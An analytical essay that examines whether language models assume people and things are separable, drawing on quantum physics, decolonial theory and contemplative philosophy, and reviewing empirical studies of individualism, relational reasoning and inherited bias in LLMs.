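To build those two simulated worlds, researchers would need an exact definition of separability. Physicists, social theorists, Buddhist philosophers and machine-learning engineers all use the word, or a similar one, to mean different things, and evidence against separability in one sense is often not evidence against it in the others.

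### Separate states in physics

The most exact definition of separability comes from the dispute over quantum mechanics. In *Einstein on Locality and Separability*, Howard (1985) reconstructs why Einstein never accepted quantum mechanics as a complete theory, and finds two assumptions in Einstein's letters and late papers. The first, separability, is that any two systems in different places each have their own real state. The second, locality, is that nothing done to one system can affect the other faster than light. General relativity satisfies both, but a theory can satisfy either without the other. For example, some rivals to standard quantum mechanics keep separability and give up locality.

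Einstein explained the idea to the physicist Erwin Schrödinger with two closed boxes and one ball. If you open the first box and find it empty, you know the ball is in the second. On Einstein's view, the ball was in the second box all along, so nothing travelled between the boxes when you looked. We can therefore learn about one thing by observing another, even when neither thing's state depends on the other's.

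In the same 1935 letter, Einstein wrote that the real state of a pair consists of exactly the real states of its two members. This combines what I'll call the own-state claim, that each thing has a state of its own, with the composition claim, that the states of the parts fix the state of the whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Holism and Nonseparability in Physics* gives a more lenient version of the composition claim, which also counts the parts' spatial arrangement. For example, the bricks in a Lego house fix its shape only when their positions are included.

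Neither claim implies that things don't interact. Every molecule in a boiling kettle pushes and pulls on its neighbours, yet the energy of each molecule and the forces at each point fully account for the boiling. Howard even argues that interaction requires separability, because it takes two systems to interact, and two systems that aren't separable are really one. So ignoring the influence of one thing on another is a different mistake from wrongly assuming separability in Einstein's sense.

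### The singlet state

The composition claim fails in quantum mechanics, and two particles are enough to show it. Each has a property called spin, which a physicist can measure along any direction, always with the result "up" or "down". In the singlet state, the pair is described by

$$|\psi\rangle = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\big(|{\uparrow}\rangle_A|{\downarrow}\rangle_B - |{\downarrow}\rangle_A|{\uparrow}\rangle_B\big).$$

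The two terms stand for "A up, B down" and the reverse. Squaring the number in front of a term gives its probability, which here is 1/2 for each. Now suppose that A had a complete quantum state of its own, $a|{\uparrow}\rangle + b|{\downarrow}\rangle$, and B had $c|{\uparrow}\rangle + d|{\downarrow}\rangle$. The state of the pair would be their product:

$$ac\,|{\uparrow\uparrow}\rangle + ad\,|{\uparrow\downarrow}\rangle + bc\,|{\downarrow\uparrow}\rangle + bd\,|{\downarrow\downarrow}\rangle.$$

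The singlet has no "up, up" term, so $ac$ must be zero, which means that $a$ or $c$ is zero. But if $a$ is zero then so is $ad$, and if $c$ is zero then so is $bc$, and both must be nonzero in the singlet. The singlet therefore can't be written as a product of two separate states.

Physicists can still give each particle a less complete description, called a mixed state, which contains the probability of every result for measurements on that particle alone. For each particle in the singlet, up and down are equally likely in every direction. But other pairs have the same mixed states. One is a triplet state, which is the singlet with a plus sign in place of the minus. Another comes from a machine that emits ordinary pairs, half with A up and B down and half with A down and B up, much like Einstein's ball.

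| Pair | Each particle alone | Both measured vertically | Both measured horizontally |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singlet | half up, half down | always opposite | always opposite |
| Triplet | half up, half down | always opposite | always the same |
| Ordinary mixture | half up, half down | always opposite | opposite half the time |

Someone who knew everything about A alone and everything about B alone could not tell which kind of pair they had. Knowing where the particles are wouldn't help either.

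Einstein concluded that the quantum description leaves something out. Perhaps each particle carries hidden instructions for every measurement. In 1964 John Bell showed that this idea has testable consequences. A simplified version of his argument uses three directions 120° apart. Singlet pairs always give opposite results along the same direction, so B's instructions must be the reverse of A's. Each of A's three instructions gives one of only two possible answers, so at least two of the instructions agree. If A is measured along one of those two directions and B along the other, their results will be opposite. So if physicists pick two different directions at random, they should get opposite results at least a third of the time. Quantum mechanics predicts $\cos^2 60° = 1/4$, and experiments of this type confirm the quantum predictions.

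This argument assumes locality, meaning that the choice of measurement on A can't change the result on B, so one can keep separability by giving up locality. Howard would rather give up separability, since relativity depends on locality and quantum mechanics is already a successful non-separable theory.

Other philosophers dispute the definition. Murgueitio Ramírez argues in *Separating Einstein's Separability* that Einstein's principle never included the composition claim and is compatible with entanglement, the relation between particles like those in the singlet. Winsberg and Fine, in *Quantum Life* (2003), defend a looser definition on which even the parts of an entangled pair count as separable. Whether a system is separable also depends on how one divides it. In a hydrogen atom, the electron and the proton are entangled. If a physicist describes the atom instead by the motion of its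 centre of mass and the relative motion of the electron and proton, those two motions are not entangled, so the mathematics alone doesn't determine what the parts are.

### Separate groups

The philosopher Ferreira da Silva uses "separability" quite differently in *On Difference Without Separability*. The essay first applies the word to Kant's view that we can know things only as they appear in space and time and through the mind's own categories. Later, it uses the word for the principle that society is a whole made of formally separate parts. Most of the political argument depends on this later meaning.

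Ferreira da Silva's main example is Europe's response to refugees in the mid-2010s. If cultures are separate units with fixed moral characters, people who arrive at a border are strangers before anyone knows anything about them, and a government can more easily justify walls and deportations. Ferreira da Silva says the anthropologist Franz Boas explained differences between peoples by culture instead of biology but still treated those peoples as separate. Borrowing from Leibniz, Ferreira da Silva wants us to imagine each existing thing as an expression of all the others, so that people would still differ without being divided into separate kinds.

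This criticism of sealed-off cultures is persuasive, and one needn't accept Leibniz to agree with it. But the refugee example also counts in favour of separateness. An asylum claim belongs to an individual, and a fair official decides it on what that individual has to fear. An official who sees the applicant only as a sample of a foreign culture overlooks that individual. Treating persons as separate is therefore part of the remedy for what the essay mainly criticises, which is treating groups as separate.

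Andreotti takes the phrase "difference without separability" from this essay. *Gesturing Towards Decolonial Futures* (Stein, Andreotti and colleagues, 2020) describes modern society as a house. Its foundation is the separation of humans from the rest of nature, which also ranks beings by their usefulness. Enlightenment knowledge and nation-states are the walls, and global capitalism is the roof. The house depends on land and labour taken from people outside it.

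Stein and colleagues think people hold on to separability partly because they want what it promises, such as a freedom in which responsibility to others is optional. They have found that this is why more information about colonial history often changes little. Because they don't treat separability mainly as a false belief, their view is harder to fit into the critique, which is about missed facts. On their account, a person could know every fact about interdependence and still live as if it were optional. Presumably a chatbot could also describe ecology accurately and still treat interdependence as optional.

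*Giving some very precise attention to AI* (Corrigan, 2025) quotes Andreotti as writing that all systems, AI included, are "embedded in the relational metabolism of life". This is plainly true if it means that AI depends on other things, since data centres need electricity and water, and language models need text that people wrote. But a system can depend on other things and still be separable. A kettle needs a stove, for example, and its molecules still have their own states.

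### Separate selves

Contemplative writers are mostly concerned with the boundary people feel between self and world. Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025), in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, define non-duality as dissolving strict boundaries between self and other and recognising a more unified awareness from which they emerge. They draw on Nāgārjuna, an Indian Buddhist philosopher of about the second century, who argued that nothing has a nature of its own, because everything depends on its causes, its parts and how we conceive of it. This denies much more than the composition claim. For example, a boiling kettle satisfies Einstein's principle but has no nature of its own in Nāgārjuna's sense.

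Einstein's views illustrate how independent these ideas are. *Quantum holism* (Ismael and Schaffer, 2016) opens with two of his letters. In one, to the physicist Max Born, he insists that what is real in one part of space should exist independently of what is real in another. In the other, he calls the experience of oneself as separate from the rest of the universe "a kind of optical delusion". These views are compatible because distant objects can have their own states even if a person who feels cut off from the world is mistaken about their place in it.

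Laukkonen and colleagues also hope that an AI that understood interdependence would naturally care about everyone's well-being as continuous with its own. But recognizing dependence alone doesn't guarantee such care, since slaveholders knew very well how much they depended on the people they enslaved.

### Separate classes and factors

Two technical terms in machine learning sound related to all this but aren't. Two classes of inputs are linearly separable if a flat surface divides their embeddings, so that for some list of weights $w$ and some number $b$,

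$$w \cdot x + b > 0 \text{ for one class and } w \cdot x + b < 0 \text{ for the other.}$$

Suppose a toy model represents each adult by two numbers, their age and how many young children are in their care. A line at 0.5 children perfectly separates carers from everyone else, even though being a carer is a relation to someone else. So we can't infer from a clean division between two classes that belonging to either one is independent of other people.

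Engineers also use "disentangled" for a representation that stores different factors, such as an object's colour and size, in different dimensions. This separates an object's properties from one another, not the object from its surroundings. "Entangled" here means that the factors are mixed, and a model with heavily mixed factors could still represent the world as a collection of isolated things. So tidy clusters or axes inside a network are no evidence for step 2.

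### Four hard cases

A river is separable even though its water constantly changes and nobody can say exactly where it ends and the wet bank begins. A list of where every drop is and how it is moving would determine how the whole river is flowing. An engineer who studies only the channel may still fail to predict a flood after farmers drain their fields upstream, because the engineer has left out a cause.

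A company consists largely of relations to others, such as debts, contracts and licences. A court can dissolve it without changing anything physical, so an inventory of its buildings would not show whether it is solvent or still exists. Accountants routinely have to take such relations into account. If one subsidiary sells goods to another for £10 million more than they cost, the seller's books show a £10 million profit, but the group has earned nothing until someone outside it buys the goods. To calculate the group's profit correctly, accountants have to know who sold to whom and cancel the internal sales.

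A woman becomes a grandmother when her daughter gives birth on another continent, even if she hasn't heard the news. Philosophers call this a Cambridge change. Only her relation to someone else has changed, so no examination of her could detect it, even though it looks like an instant effect at a distance. "Parent" and "child" also describe relations, as anyone who understands the words knows. A newborn's dependence on its caregiver for warmth, food and survival is more substantial, and a forecast based on the baby's state alone would soon go wrong. That dependence is causal and runs mostly one way, whereas entanglement is mutual.

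The human body contains roughly as many bacterial cells as human ones. Many of the bacteria live in the gut, where they help digest fibre and keep harmful species in check. A strong antibiotic prescribed for an infection elsewhere may kill some of them, leaving room for *Clostridioides difficile* to multiply and cause diarrhoea that can be dangerous. A transplant of gut bacteria from a healthy donor often stops the *C. difficile* infection from coming back. A doctor who considers only the patient's human cells would misunderstand both the illness and the cure. Each bacterium and each human cell still has its own state, so the mistake is in where the doctor draws the patient's boundary.

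None of these cases violates Einstein's principle, at least in the version that allows for how the parts are arranged and related. If the critique were about separability in the physicist's sense, its most convincing everyday examples would be irrelevant.

### From particles to persons

A critic might answer that people are made of particles, so whatever is true of particles must be true of people. Ferreira da Silva hesitates over this. Using findings from physics as "poetical descriptors", as the essay proposes, doesn't commit anyone to a claim about physics. But Ferreira da Silva also asks why we shouldn't assume that humans, at the subatomic level, are entangled with everything else in the universe. Arika, the arts organisation behind *Corpus Infinitum*, an event with Ferreira da Silva, similarly asked whether social life has "something more than a merely metaphorical relationship" to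 the physical world.

The literal reading has several problems. Large warm objects constantly exchange light and air molecules with their surroundings, which spreads any quantum correlations over so many particles that no feasible measurement on two people would reveal a pattern like the singlet's. This process, called decoherence, is why treating tables and people as distinct objects works so well. The Stanford Encyclopedia also notes that in quantum field theory, entanglement between regions of space falls off rapidly with distance.

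Even if everything were strongly entangled with everything else, a nurse would be no more connected to a patient than to a stranger on another continent, so entanglement could not explain why the nurse's relation to the patient matters. If Howard is right that non-separable systems can't interact, entanglement is also a poor model for care or exploitation, which require at least two people.

The physics does not determine a view of what exists, either. *Quantum Entanglement Internality and Dependence* argues that entanglement is compatible both with structuralism, which takes relations as basic, and with monism, which takes the whole universe as basic. Ismael and Schaffer lean towards monism. When two lamps go out at the same moment, we suspect a shared power supply, and they think the connection between distant particles likewise suggests one underlying reality that shows up in two places.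 They present this as support for such interpretations, not proof. Even if they are right, much more argument would be needed to reach a claim about how people should treat each other.

Herbert Simon wrote in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) that an analogy between different kinds of system can help or mislead, depending on whether the similarities are significant or superficial. The similarities between a parent-child pair and a singlet pair are superficial, because the two share little more than the word "relation".

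Some social theorists have their own reasons for caution. *Problematising Entanglement Fetishism in IR* objects that scholars of international relations rarely question the idea that more durable relations among living things will set people free, even though some relations are worth ending.

### Near-decomposability

The best general defence of separability is also Simon's. He noticed that many complex systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that the connections within each part are much stronger than the connections between the parts. Each part behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run it depends on the others "in only an aggregate way" (quoted in *Complex systems*, 2011). Simon thought this was especially clear in formal organisations, where people in one department deal mostly with each other.

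Simon's own illustration was heat in a building, and a small version makes the point precise. Take two rooms in a perfectly insulated building, with two desks in each. The desks in the warm room are at 24° and 16°, and those in the cool room at 14° and 6°. Heat passes easily between desks in the same room, at a rate of 1 per hour for each degree of difference, but the wall between the rooms lets through only a hundredth as much between each desk and its counterpart. After $t$ hours, the differences are

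$$\text{between desks in a room: } 8e^{-2t}, \qquad \text{between the rooms' averages: } 10e^{-0.02t}.$$

After two hours, the desks in each room differ by about 0.15°, while the rooms still differ by 9.6°. Someone who treated the warm room as isolated would predict an average of 20° and be wrong by only 0.2°. After 100 hours, the same prediction would be wrong by 4.3°. Correcting it would require only the other room's average temperature, not the temperature of each desk.

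Ignoring weak connections is therefore safe only for predictions about the near future, though it greatly reduces the data a learner needs in a scene of 100 objects. Einstein gave another reason to assume separability. He wrote in 1948 that nobody could formulate or test physical laws without "such a clean separation". If every result depended on everything in the universe, no experiment could isolate a cause.

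Weak connections can also matter for reasons other than time. *Simon on complexity* (2013) points out that small differences can grow into large ones in chaotic systems, such as turbulent fluids. If an ignored influence shifts a system by one millionth and the error doubles every hour, the error will be as large as the quantity being predicted after 20 hours. Weak connections can also add up. A fishing boat that takes a thousandth of the stock each year can reasonably treat the number of fish as given, but a thousand boats doing the same would take the whole stock. Much of what Stein and colleagues object to, such as costs that fall on people outside the house, adds up in this way.

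### Consent and rights

The reason for treating people as separate is moral. Some decisions belong to one person, even if people causally influence one another. A surgeon may not operate on a competent patient who refuses, even if ten relatives agree to the surgery. John Rawls objected to utilitarianism on similar grounds, because it adds up gains and losses as if they all happened to one person. If a policy takes 10 units of welfare from one person and gives twenty others 1 unit each, total welfare rises by 10, but the person who lost receives none of the gains.

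Under coverture, a doctrine of English common law, husband and wife were legally one person. In practice the husband controlled most of the property, and the wife generally couldn't make contracts or sue in her own name. A relational critic can fairly reply that this was domination, which is not what they propose. But coverture shows that anyone who wants to treat people as less separate has to explain who will decide when those people disagree, and neither Ferreira da Silva nor Stein and colleagues offer a general answer.

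Individual consent has its own failures, though. Full siblings share about half of the DNA that varies between people, so someone who uploads a genetic profile to a genealogy website also reveals a lot about a sibling who never agreed to it. In 2018 police in California identified a serial killer through profiles that distant relatives had uploaded. Consent also means less when the person giving it depends on the person asking, as when an employer asks an employee for a favour. The remedy in these cases is to ask who else is affected and whether the person could really have said no, since abolishing separate persons would not help.

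### The defensible version of step 3

Read literally, step 3 of the critique is the claim that separability is false in important cases. Separability probably is false for quantum systems, on most definitions, but those cases don't bear on persons. The claim is easier to defend for people and everyday things if separability is treated as an approximation that is usually good but fails when a description refers to someone else, when the boundary is in the wrong place, or when weak influences build up over time or are numerous enough to add up. This is a weaker claim than Andreotti or Ferreira da Silva want, since both object to separability as a foundation and not just to its misuse.

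It also changes what the blind spot would be. A doctor who treats a broken wrist can safely ignore the patient's family. If the same patient comes back with scabies, a contagious skin infestation, the doctor has to treat the whole household at the same time, or the family will probably pass the mites back. The patient is as separate from the family on the second visit as on the first. A doctor with the blind spot would treat only the patient both times, which is the right treatment for the wrist but not for the scabies.

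## Whether language models treat people and things as separate

A language model with this blind spot would consider only the patient when asked about scabies, just as it would when asked about a broken wrist. Nobody appears to have tested models on matched cases like these. Researchers have mostly looked instead for individualism in models' activations, survey answers and advice, and a few have studied how models handle relations.

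In 2023, Harding proposed a standard for saying that a network represents something. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies its three conditions to neural networks: a pattern of activations must carry information about the thing, the network must use that information in a task, and it must be possible for the pattern to misrepresent the thing. The second condition matters because people can often extract more information from a network than the network uses. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) gives the example of location, which a researcher might recover from a model's activations without showing that the model uses it to tell places apart. *Representation in large language models* (2025) would drop the third condition, but the critique needs it because a blind spot is a systematic misrepresentation.

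Separability is an assumption, so it is harder to find in a model than a fact about location. A model can represent independence well enough to explain what a hermit is without assuming that people in general are independent. The assumption would show in how a model responds when the prompt doesn't say whether people or things are separate. Good evidence for step 2, the claim that the shared representation encodes separability, would be a measurable default toward separateness that appears in unrelated models and changes their answers.

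### A direction for "communal"

In *The Democratic Ontology Deficit*, Ceresa and Ceresa (2026) come closest to looking for such a default inside a network. They argue that democracy depends on people understanding themselves as holders of roles in a shared public life, and they suspect that language models represent people as independent individuals. They divide civic life into four parts and choose a word for each: "communal" for role, "collaborative" for purpose, "obligated" for responsibility and "accountable" for relationship.

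They used representation engineering, a method from Zou and colleagues (2023). They wrote 100 everyday situations, such as a child falling over in a park with no parent nearby, and turned each into two prompts that differ only in one identity word. One prompt tells the model to pretend to be "a communal person", and the other "an independent person". They recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt, about two thirds of the way through the network, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The difference mostly reflects the swapped word. From 80 of these pairs they extracted the main direction of the differences, called a reading vector, and used it to sort the other 20 pairs, all correctly.

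They then took 35 new situations with no identity word. In one, a group is close to deciding something that will have consequences for people outside the room. Each ends by asking what you would do. The position of these neutral prompts along the reading vector is supposed to reveal the model's default. If $v$ is the reading vector, $h$ the activations for a neutral prompt, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ the average positions of the "independent" and "communal" prompts, the score is

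$$s = \frac{v \cdot h - m_0}{m_1 - m_0}.$$

A score of 0 means the neutral prompt is level with the independent person, and 1 means it is level with the communal one. Scores can also fall below 0 or above 1. The last row of the table applies the same method to honesty as a benchmark.

| Contrast | Llama 2 (13B) | Mistral (7B) | Llama 3 (8B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| communal / independent | −0.047 | 0.008 | −0.039 |
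| collaborative / independent | 0.146 | 0.088 | 0.334 |
| obligated / independent | 0.219 | 0.052 | −0.176 |
| accountable / independent | 0.810 | 0.326 | 0.801 |
| honest / untruthful | 0.707 | 0.728 | 0.905 |

In all three models, the neutral prompts score the same as the independent person on the communal scale. Ceresa and Ceresa conclude that the models' default view of everyday life is "atomized individualism". They attribute this to the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, which has targeted honesty but never civic life. Llama 3, which had one more generation of that training than Llama 2, scores higher on honesty but the same on the communal scale.

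The accountability scores suggest the opposite. In both Llama models, the neutral prompts are close to the accountable person and far from the independent one. This is an odd result for a model that represents people as self-contained, because a person is always accountable to somebody. Ceresa and Ceresa also compared "civic" with eight other words in Llama 2. The neutral prompts were nearer to "independent" (0.202), "professional" (0.298) and "analytical" (0.328) than to "civic", but nearer to "civic" than to "transactional" (0.654), "procedural" (0.721) or "detached" (0.746). "Detached", which is probably the closest of these words to what critics mean by separability, was the furthest from the neutral prompts.

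### What the scores can support

A score near zero is weaker evidence than it looks. The reading vector captures what the word "communal" adds to a prompt, and a prompt without that word lacks it. If the experiment used "a musical person" and "an independent person" instead, the neutral prompts would probably score near zero too, but that wouldn't show that the model assumes people are unmusical. Ceresa and Ceresa don't report a control of this kind.

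One of Ceresa and Ceresa's own checks makes the problem more serious. A vector extracted from "civic" and any one of the eight other words also separated "civic" from the remaining seven almost perfectly. They take this to mean that every contrast finds the same direction, which represents being civic. But if there is only one direction, the neutral prompts have only one position on it, and their score depends on where the comparison word lies. For example, if civic prompts average 10 on this line, independent ones 2.5, detached ones −14 and neutral ones 4, the neutral prompts score 1.5/7.5 = 0.2 against "independent" and 18/24 = 0.75 against "detached". The same default would then count as strongly independent in the first comparison and as civic in the second, and these scores are almost exactly what they found.

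Other word choices can also affect the score. Replacing "independent" with "individual" as the opposite of "communal" raised it from 0.008 to 0.291 in Mistral and from −0.039 to 0.376 in Llama 3. Replacing "communal" with "embedded" hardly changed the result in Llama 2, but "an embedded person" is at least as strange a phrase as "a communal person". Many of the 35 situations are about broken promises, hidden errors and whether to speak up, so they could raise the accountability score however the model represents people.

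Comparing the civic words with honesty is also unfair. Developers train models not to be untruthful, so a default far from "untruthful" is to be expected, but there is nothing wrong with being independent. On civic life, Llama 3's responsibility score fell, but its score for collaborative purpose against independence more than doubled.

All three models are small and date from 2023 or 2024, and Ceresa and Ceresa acknowledge that they did not test behaviour. Even a perfect measurement of independence would cover only part of separability, because someone can act independently, and admire others who do, while knowing how much people depend on each other.

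### From a direction to a choice

In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) took the step that Ceresa and Ceresa left out, though for different values. They turned questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, into 600 dilemmas with two options each. In one, a company considers replacing religious holidays with elective ones. They gave the dilemmas to three open models with three or four billion parameters each, and measured each model's preference by the probabilities it assigned to the two answers.

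From half of the dilemmas they calculated the average difference $v$ between the activations for the two kinds of option, such as traditional and secular. Then, while the model answered the other half, they added a multiple of that difference to its activations:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

This shifted the models' choices, much more in some models than in others, and mostly left their general abilities intact. But pushing the models along one cultural dimension also moved them along another, much as the two dimensions correlate among people. Steering along a direction labelled "individualism" could likewise shift several other values. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) includes a pilot study on individualism, which found internal features that move a model's stance towards or away from collectivism.

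So directions of this sort can affect choices, but this doesn't show that they normally do. A hard enough push along a direction may change a model's answers even if its activations rarely vary that way on their own. Removing the direction would be a better test. If the model still gave individualist answers without it, something else must have produced them.

### Individualism in advice and surveys

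Behaviour is easier to measure than activations, and researchers can measure it in commercial models whose activations are secret. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, put ten personal dilemmas to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on behalf of users from ten countries. In one, the user's family is arranging their marriage to someone they feel nothing for. Two other language models rated the advice from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and Jeripity Venkata compared the ratings with survey answers from each country, rescaled to the same range. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points.

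There were two exceptions. Advice for Japanese users was 0.43 points *less* individualist than the Japanese survey answers, perhaps because the models had learned an outdated stereotype. When users wanted to challenge a manager, all three models tended to recommend more deference than the surveys would predict.

The gap of 0.76 is hard to interpret because it is the difference between two kinds of measurement. For example, the benchmark for advice on arranged marriage is how acceptable people in the user's country find divorce. Advice to American users scored 4.23, while the ten American benchmarks average about 3.6, so the models seem too individualist even for the United States, by almost as much as they do overall. Either the models really are too individualist for Americans, or the two scales aren't comparable.

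The ratings are more informative without the benchmarks. Advice to Indian users averaged about 3.0, which the scale defines as balanced, so the average shifted by more than a full point with the user's nationality. A fixed assumption about what people are shouldn't vary that way. The gap was widest on women's careers after marriage and on arranged marriage, where the advice was that the decision belonged to the user. That is a view about consent, and it doesn't have to rest on a mistake about how much the user and the family depend on each other.

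The best evidence for the requirement that the default appear in unrelated models is a comparison of ten Chinese and ten American models. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave the models two surveys of moral values and compared their answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. All the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model it was Chinese, made only a small difference. Chinese models leaned slightly less towards American answers on the survey about which actions are justifiable, but this effect was only a tenth the size of the overall lean.

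One of the surveys is poorly suited to this comparison, since even the Chinese participants' average answers were slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people. Haslett and colleagues checked for this and found that every model leaned further towards the Americans than the Chinese average did. The models therefore do seem to share a default, but it concerns how they rank things like loyalty, purity and equality. People who rank these differently can agree completely about who depends on whom.

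Psychologists ask about the boundary between self and others more directly by showing people pairs of circles that overlap to different degrees and asking which pair best represents a relationship. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, gave tests of this kind to GPT and to ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. Both leaned towards independence in English and towards interdependence in Chinese. According to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds*, asking a model in English to answer as a Chinese person also shifted its answers noticeably. If these results are right, the models don't give all users the same view of the self.

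Sun and Wang (2025) repeated the study in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs* with eight models and many more questions, which they wrote themselves because the original ones were not public. The language of the prompt had no consistent effect, and on the circles only ERNIE's answers depended on it. These results remove some of the evidence that models can easily leave an individualist default, but they don't show that models have one, because a model that answers alike in both languages could be individualist, collectivist or neither.

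### Reasoning about relations

The critique is about facts that models miss, so tests of relational thinking are more relevant to it than tests of individualism, which concern values. In one such test, a person sees the words "seagull", "sky" and "dog" and picks the two that go together. Seagull and dog are both animals, while seagull and sky are related because the bird flies there. Americans tend to pair by category and East Asians by relation. In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) expected a Chinese model to be more relational, but the American GPT-4o scored 8.10 for relational pairing and ERNIE 4.5 only 6.04. ERNIE was also less relational in Chinese than in English. Whatever the explanation, GPT-4o can clearly connect things by their relations without any prompting about interdependence.

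Another of their tests gives the critique more support. Both models read about an employee who kept arriving late, then rated ten possible causes on a seven-point scale. They rated causes within the individual higher (about 4.7) than collective ones (about 3). People often make the mistake of explaining behaviour by character and overlooking circumstances, which is one way of treating a person as separate. But the models' ratings may not be a mistake, because when one employee is repeatedly late, the cause may well be that employee.

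*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) changes only the relationship between the people in a moral case. For example, somebody breaks a law for a parent in one version and for a stranger in another. People's judgments shift a lot when the relationship brings a duty of care or loyalty. Many models' judgments shift less, or inconsistently, though some of the better models do respond when the duty is clear, such as when a sibling needs rehabilitation.

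This is the nearest thing to a measured insensitivity to relations, and it affects what models recommend, but it may not be a blind spot. A judge who treats a brother like any other defendant still knows they are related, and developers might want the same impartiality from a chatbot. To tell ignorance from impartiality, researchers need cases with a right answer. Scabies would be too easy, because medical guides tell doctors to treat the household and a model may have memorized this. An invented disease would work better. Researchers would explain in the prompt how it spreads, then check whether the model's answer addresses the other people in the house as reliably as the patient's own symptoms.

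### The tree without roots

There is less evidence about things other than people. In the best-known example, from *Ontologies in Design* (2025), Haghighi, Landay and colleagues asked GPT-4o to draw a tree. It drew a single trunk with symmetrical branches, no visible roots and nothing around it that the tree depended on. The result was much the same when they added that they were from Iran, or wrote the request in Persian. They point out that a botanist might instead imagine the fungi that exchange nutrients with the roots. They also tried first telling the model that everything in the world is connected, and argue that such starting points can change what the model shows.

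A picture of a tree without roots is weak evidence about what a model assumes, since roots are underground and most people leave them out too, even when they know a tree needs water. The example does show that what a model knows can differ from what it draws by default. GPT-4o can surely describe root fungi if asked, but a user who doesn't ask will get a tree drawn in isolation.

Haghighi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked four chatbots (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Copilot and Bard) 14 questions. The chatbots acknowledged that there are many views of what exists, but when defining a human being they started from a biological individual. Bard mentioned interconnected beings only after a request for non-Western views. The chatbots also grouped other traditions under labels such as "Indigenous ontologies" but rarely labelled Western ones as Western, as if those were the default. Haghighi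 and colleagues asked each question only once and present the exercise as exploratory. The chatbots are also several generations old, so the pattern still needs a proper study.

In their other example, the assumption lies outside the model. Generative Agents is a simulation in which a language model plays 25 characters in a virtual town. Each character has its own memory and a short description. A user can set a character's stove on fire, but her description will stay the same even if the fire changes her life. Engineers wrote this separateness into the software, so it would remain even if they replaced the language model with one that represented people in a completely different way.

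### Whether embeddings are already relational

A structural objection to step 2 would, if correct, make all this measurement unnecessary. It starts from the point in *Reality and Practice* that an embedding matters only through its similarity to other embeddings. Language models also build the representation of each word partly from the words before it, so "nurse" gets different numbers after "the patient thanked the" than after "the diver photographed a". If everything in the network exists only in relation to something else, the network seems unable to represent the world as made of independent things.

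This objection confuses the format of a representation with its content. A table of distances between islands is purely relational, because every entry concerns a pair, but it describes separate pieces of land. Conversely, the sentence "Anna is Ben's mother" consists of letters that each have their own fixed shape, but it states a relation.

An embedding space most directly shows similarity, which is different from dependence. A seagull and a dog are alike in many ways, but neither needs the other. A seagull is nothing like the sky, but it needs air to fly. A model might place "seagull" equally close to "dog", because the animals are alike, and to "sky", because people mention the two together. The distances alone wouldn't show which reason applied. Similarity also can't capture one-sided dependence, such as an infant's on its caregiver.

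This reply defeats the objection without establishing step 2, because networks can do more with embeddings than compare them. The attention layers of a language model, which determine how much each word draws on the others, multiply one embedding by a grid of learned weights $W$ before comparing it with the next. The result can differ by direction. Let "infant" be $a = (1, 0)$ and "caregiver" be $b = (0, 1)$, and let

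$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad a^\top W b = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad b^\top W a = 0.$$

The two embeddings have a similarity of zero, but the weights encode that the first depends on the second and not the other way round. A network can therefore represent one-sided dependence, but only experiments can establish whether it learns to. Researchers could tell a model about two people, ask which would be worse off if the other left, and then disable parts of the attention layers to see which parts the answer relies on. If models from different developers regularly got such questions wrong, and no part of any of them represented who depends on whom, step 2 would have the kind of support it now lacks.

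## How later systems could inherit an assumption from earlier ones

If researchers found one model with a default towards separateness, the critique would still need a reason why other models share it. Data and training may lead unrelated models to the same default, as the convergence claim would predict. Or later systems may inherit the default because engineers build them from earlier ones.

Models can inherit the same default from a shared base model even if the convergence hypothesis is false. Suppose it is false, and each model trained from scratch independently has an even chance of ending up with the default. If ten companies each train their own model from scratch, the chance that all ten models have it is $(1/2)^{10}$, or about one in a thousand. If all ten companies adapt the same base model and leave the default alone, the chance is one in two.

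A customer worried about an inherited assumption can switch to a system that wasn't developed from the same earlier models, but this won't help if unrelated models arrive at the same assumption independently.

### Fine-tuning a common base model

Most chatbots start as a base model, a network that has learned to predict a vast amount of text. Developers then fine-tune it, which means they continue its training on a much smaller set of examples, such as instructions with good answers. The new model starts fine-tuning with all of the base model's weights, and therefore all of its assumptions.

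In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested how much of a base model's bias survives fine-tuning. They trained two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on both models' instruction data, three times per combination, and tested the results for 32 cognitive biases, including anchoring, in which an irrelevant number shifts an estimate. Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. On a clustering score from −1 to 1, grouping by base scored 0.104 and grouping by data scored 0.028. Both scores are low, which means the groups overlap a lot, but fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same pattern.

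The base models hardly showed some of these biases. On a test of whether a believable conclusion sways a model's judgement of an argument, OLMo scored 0.04 before fine-tuning and T5 scored −0.03. After each was fine-tuned on its own data, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the data were swapped, the direction of the bias still followed the base model in most cases. A base model can therefore pass on a bias that testing the base model would not reveal. The two base models passed on opposite tendencies, which is evidence that models inherit this particular bias rather than develop it independently.

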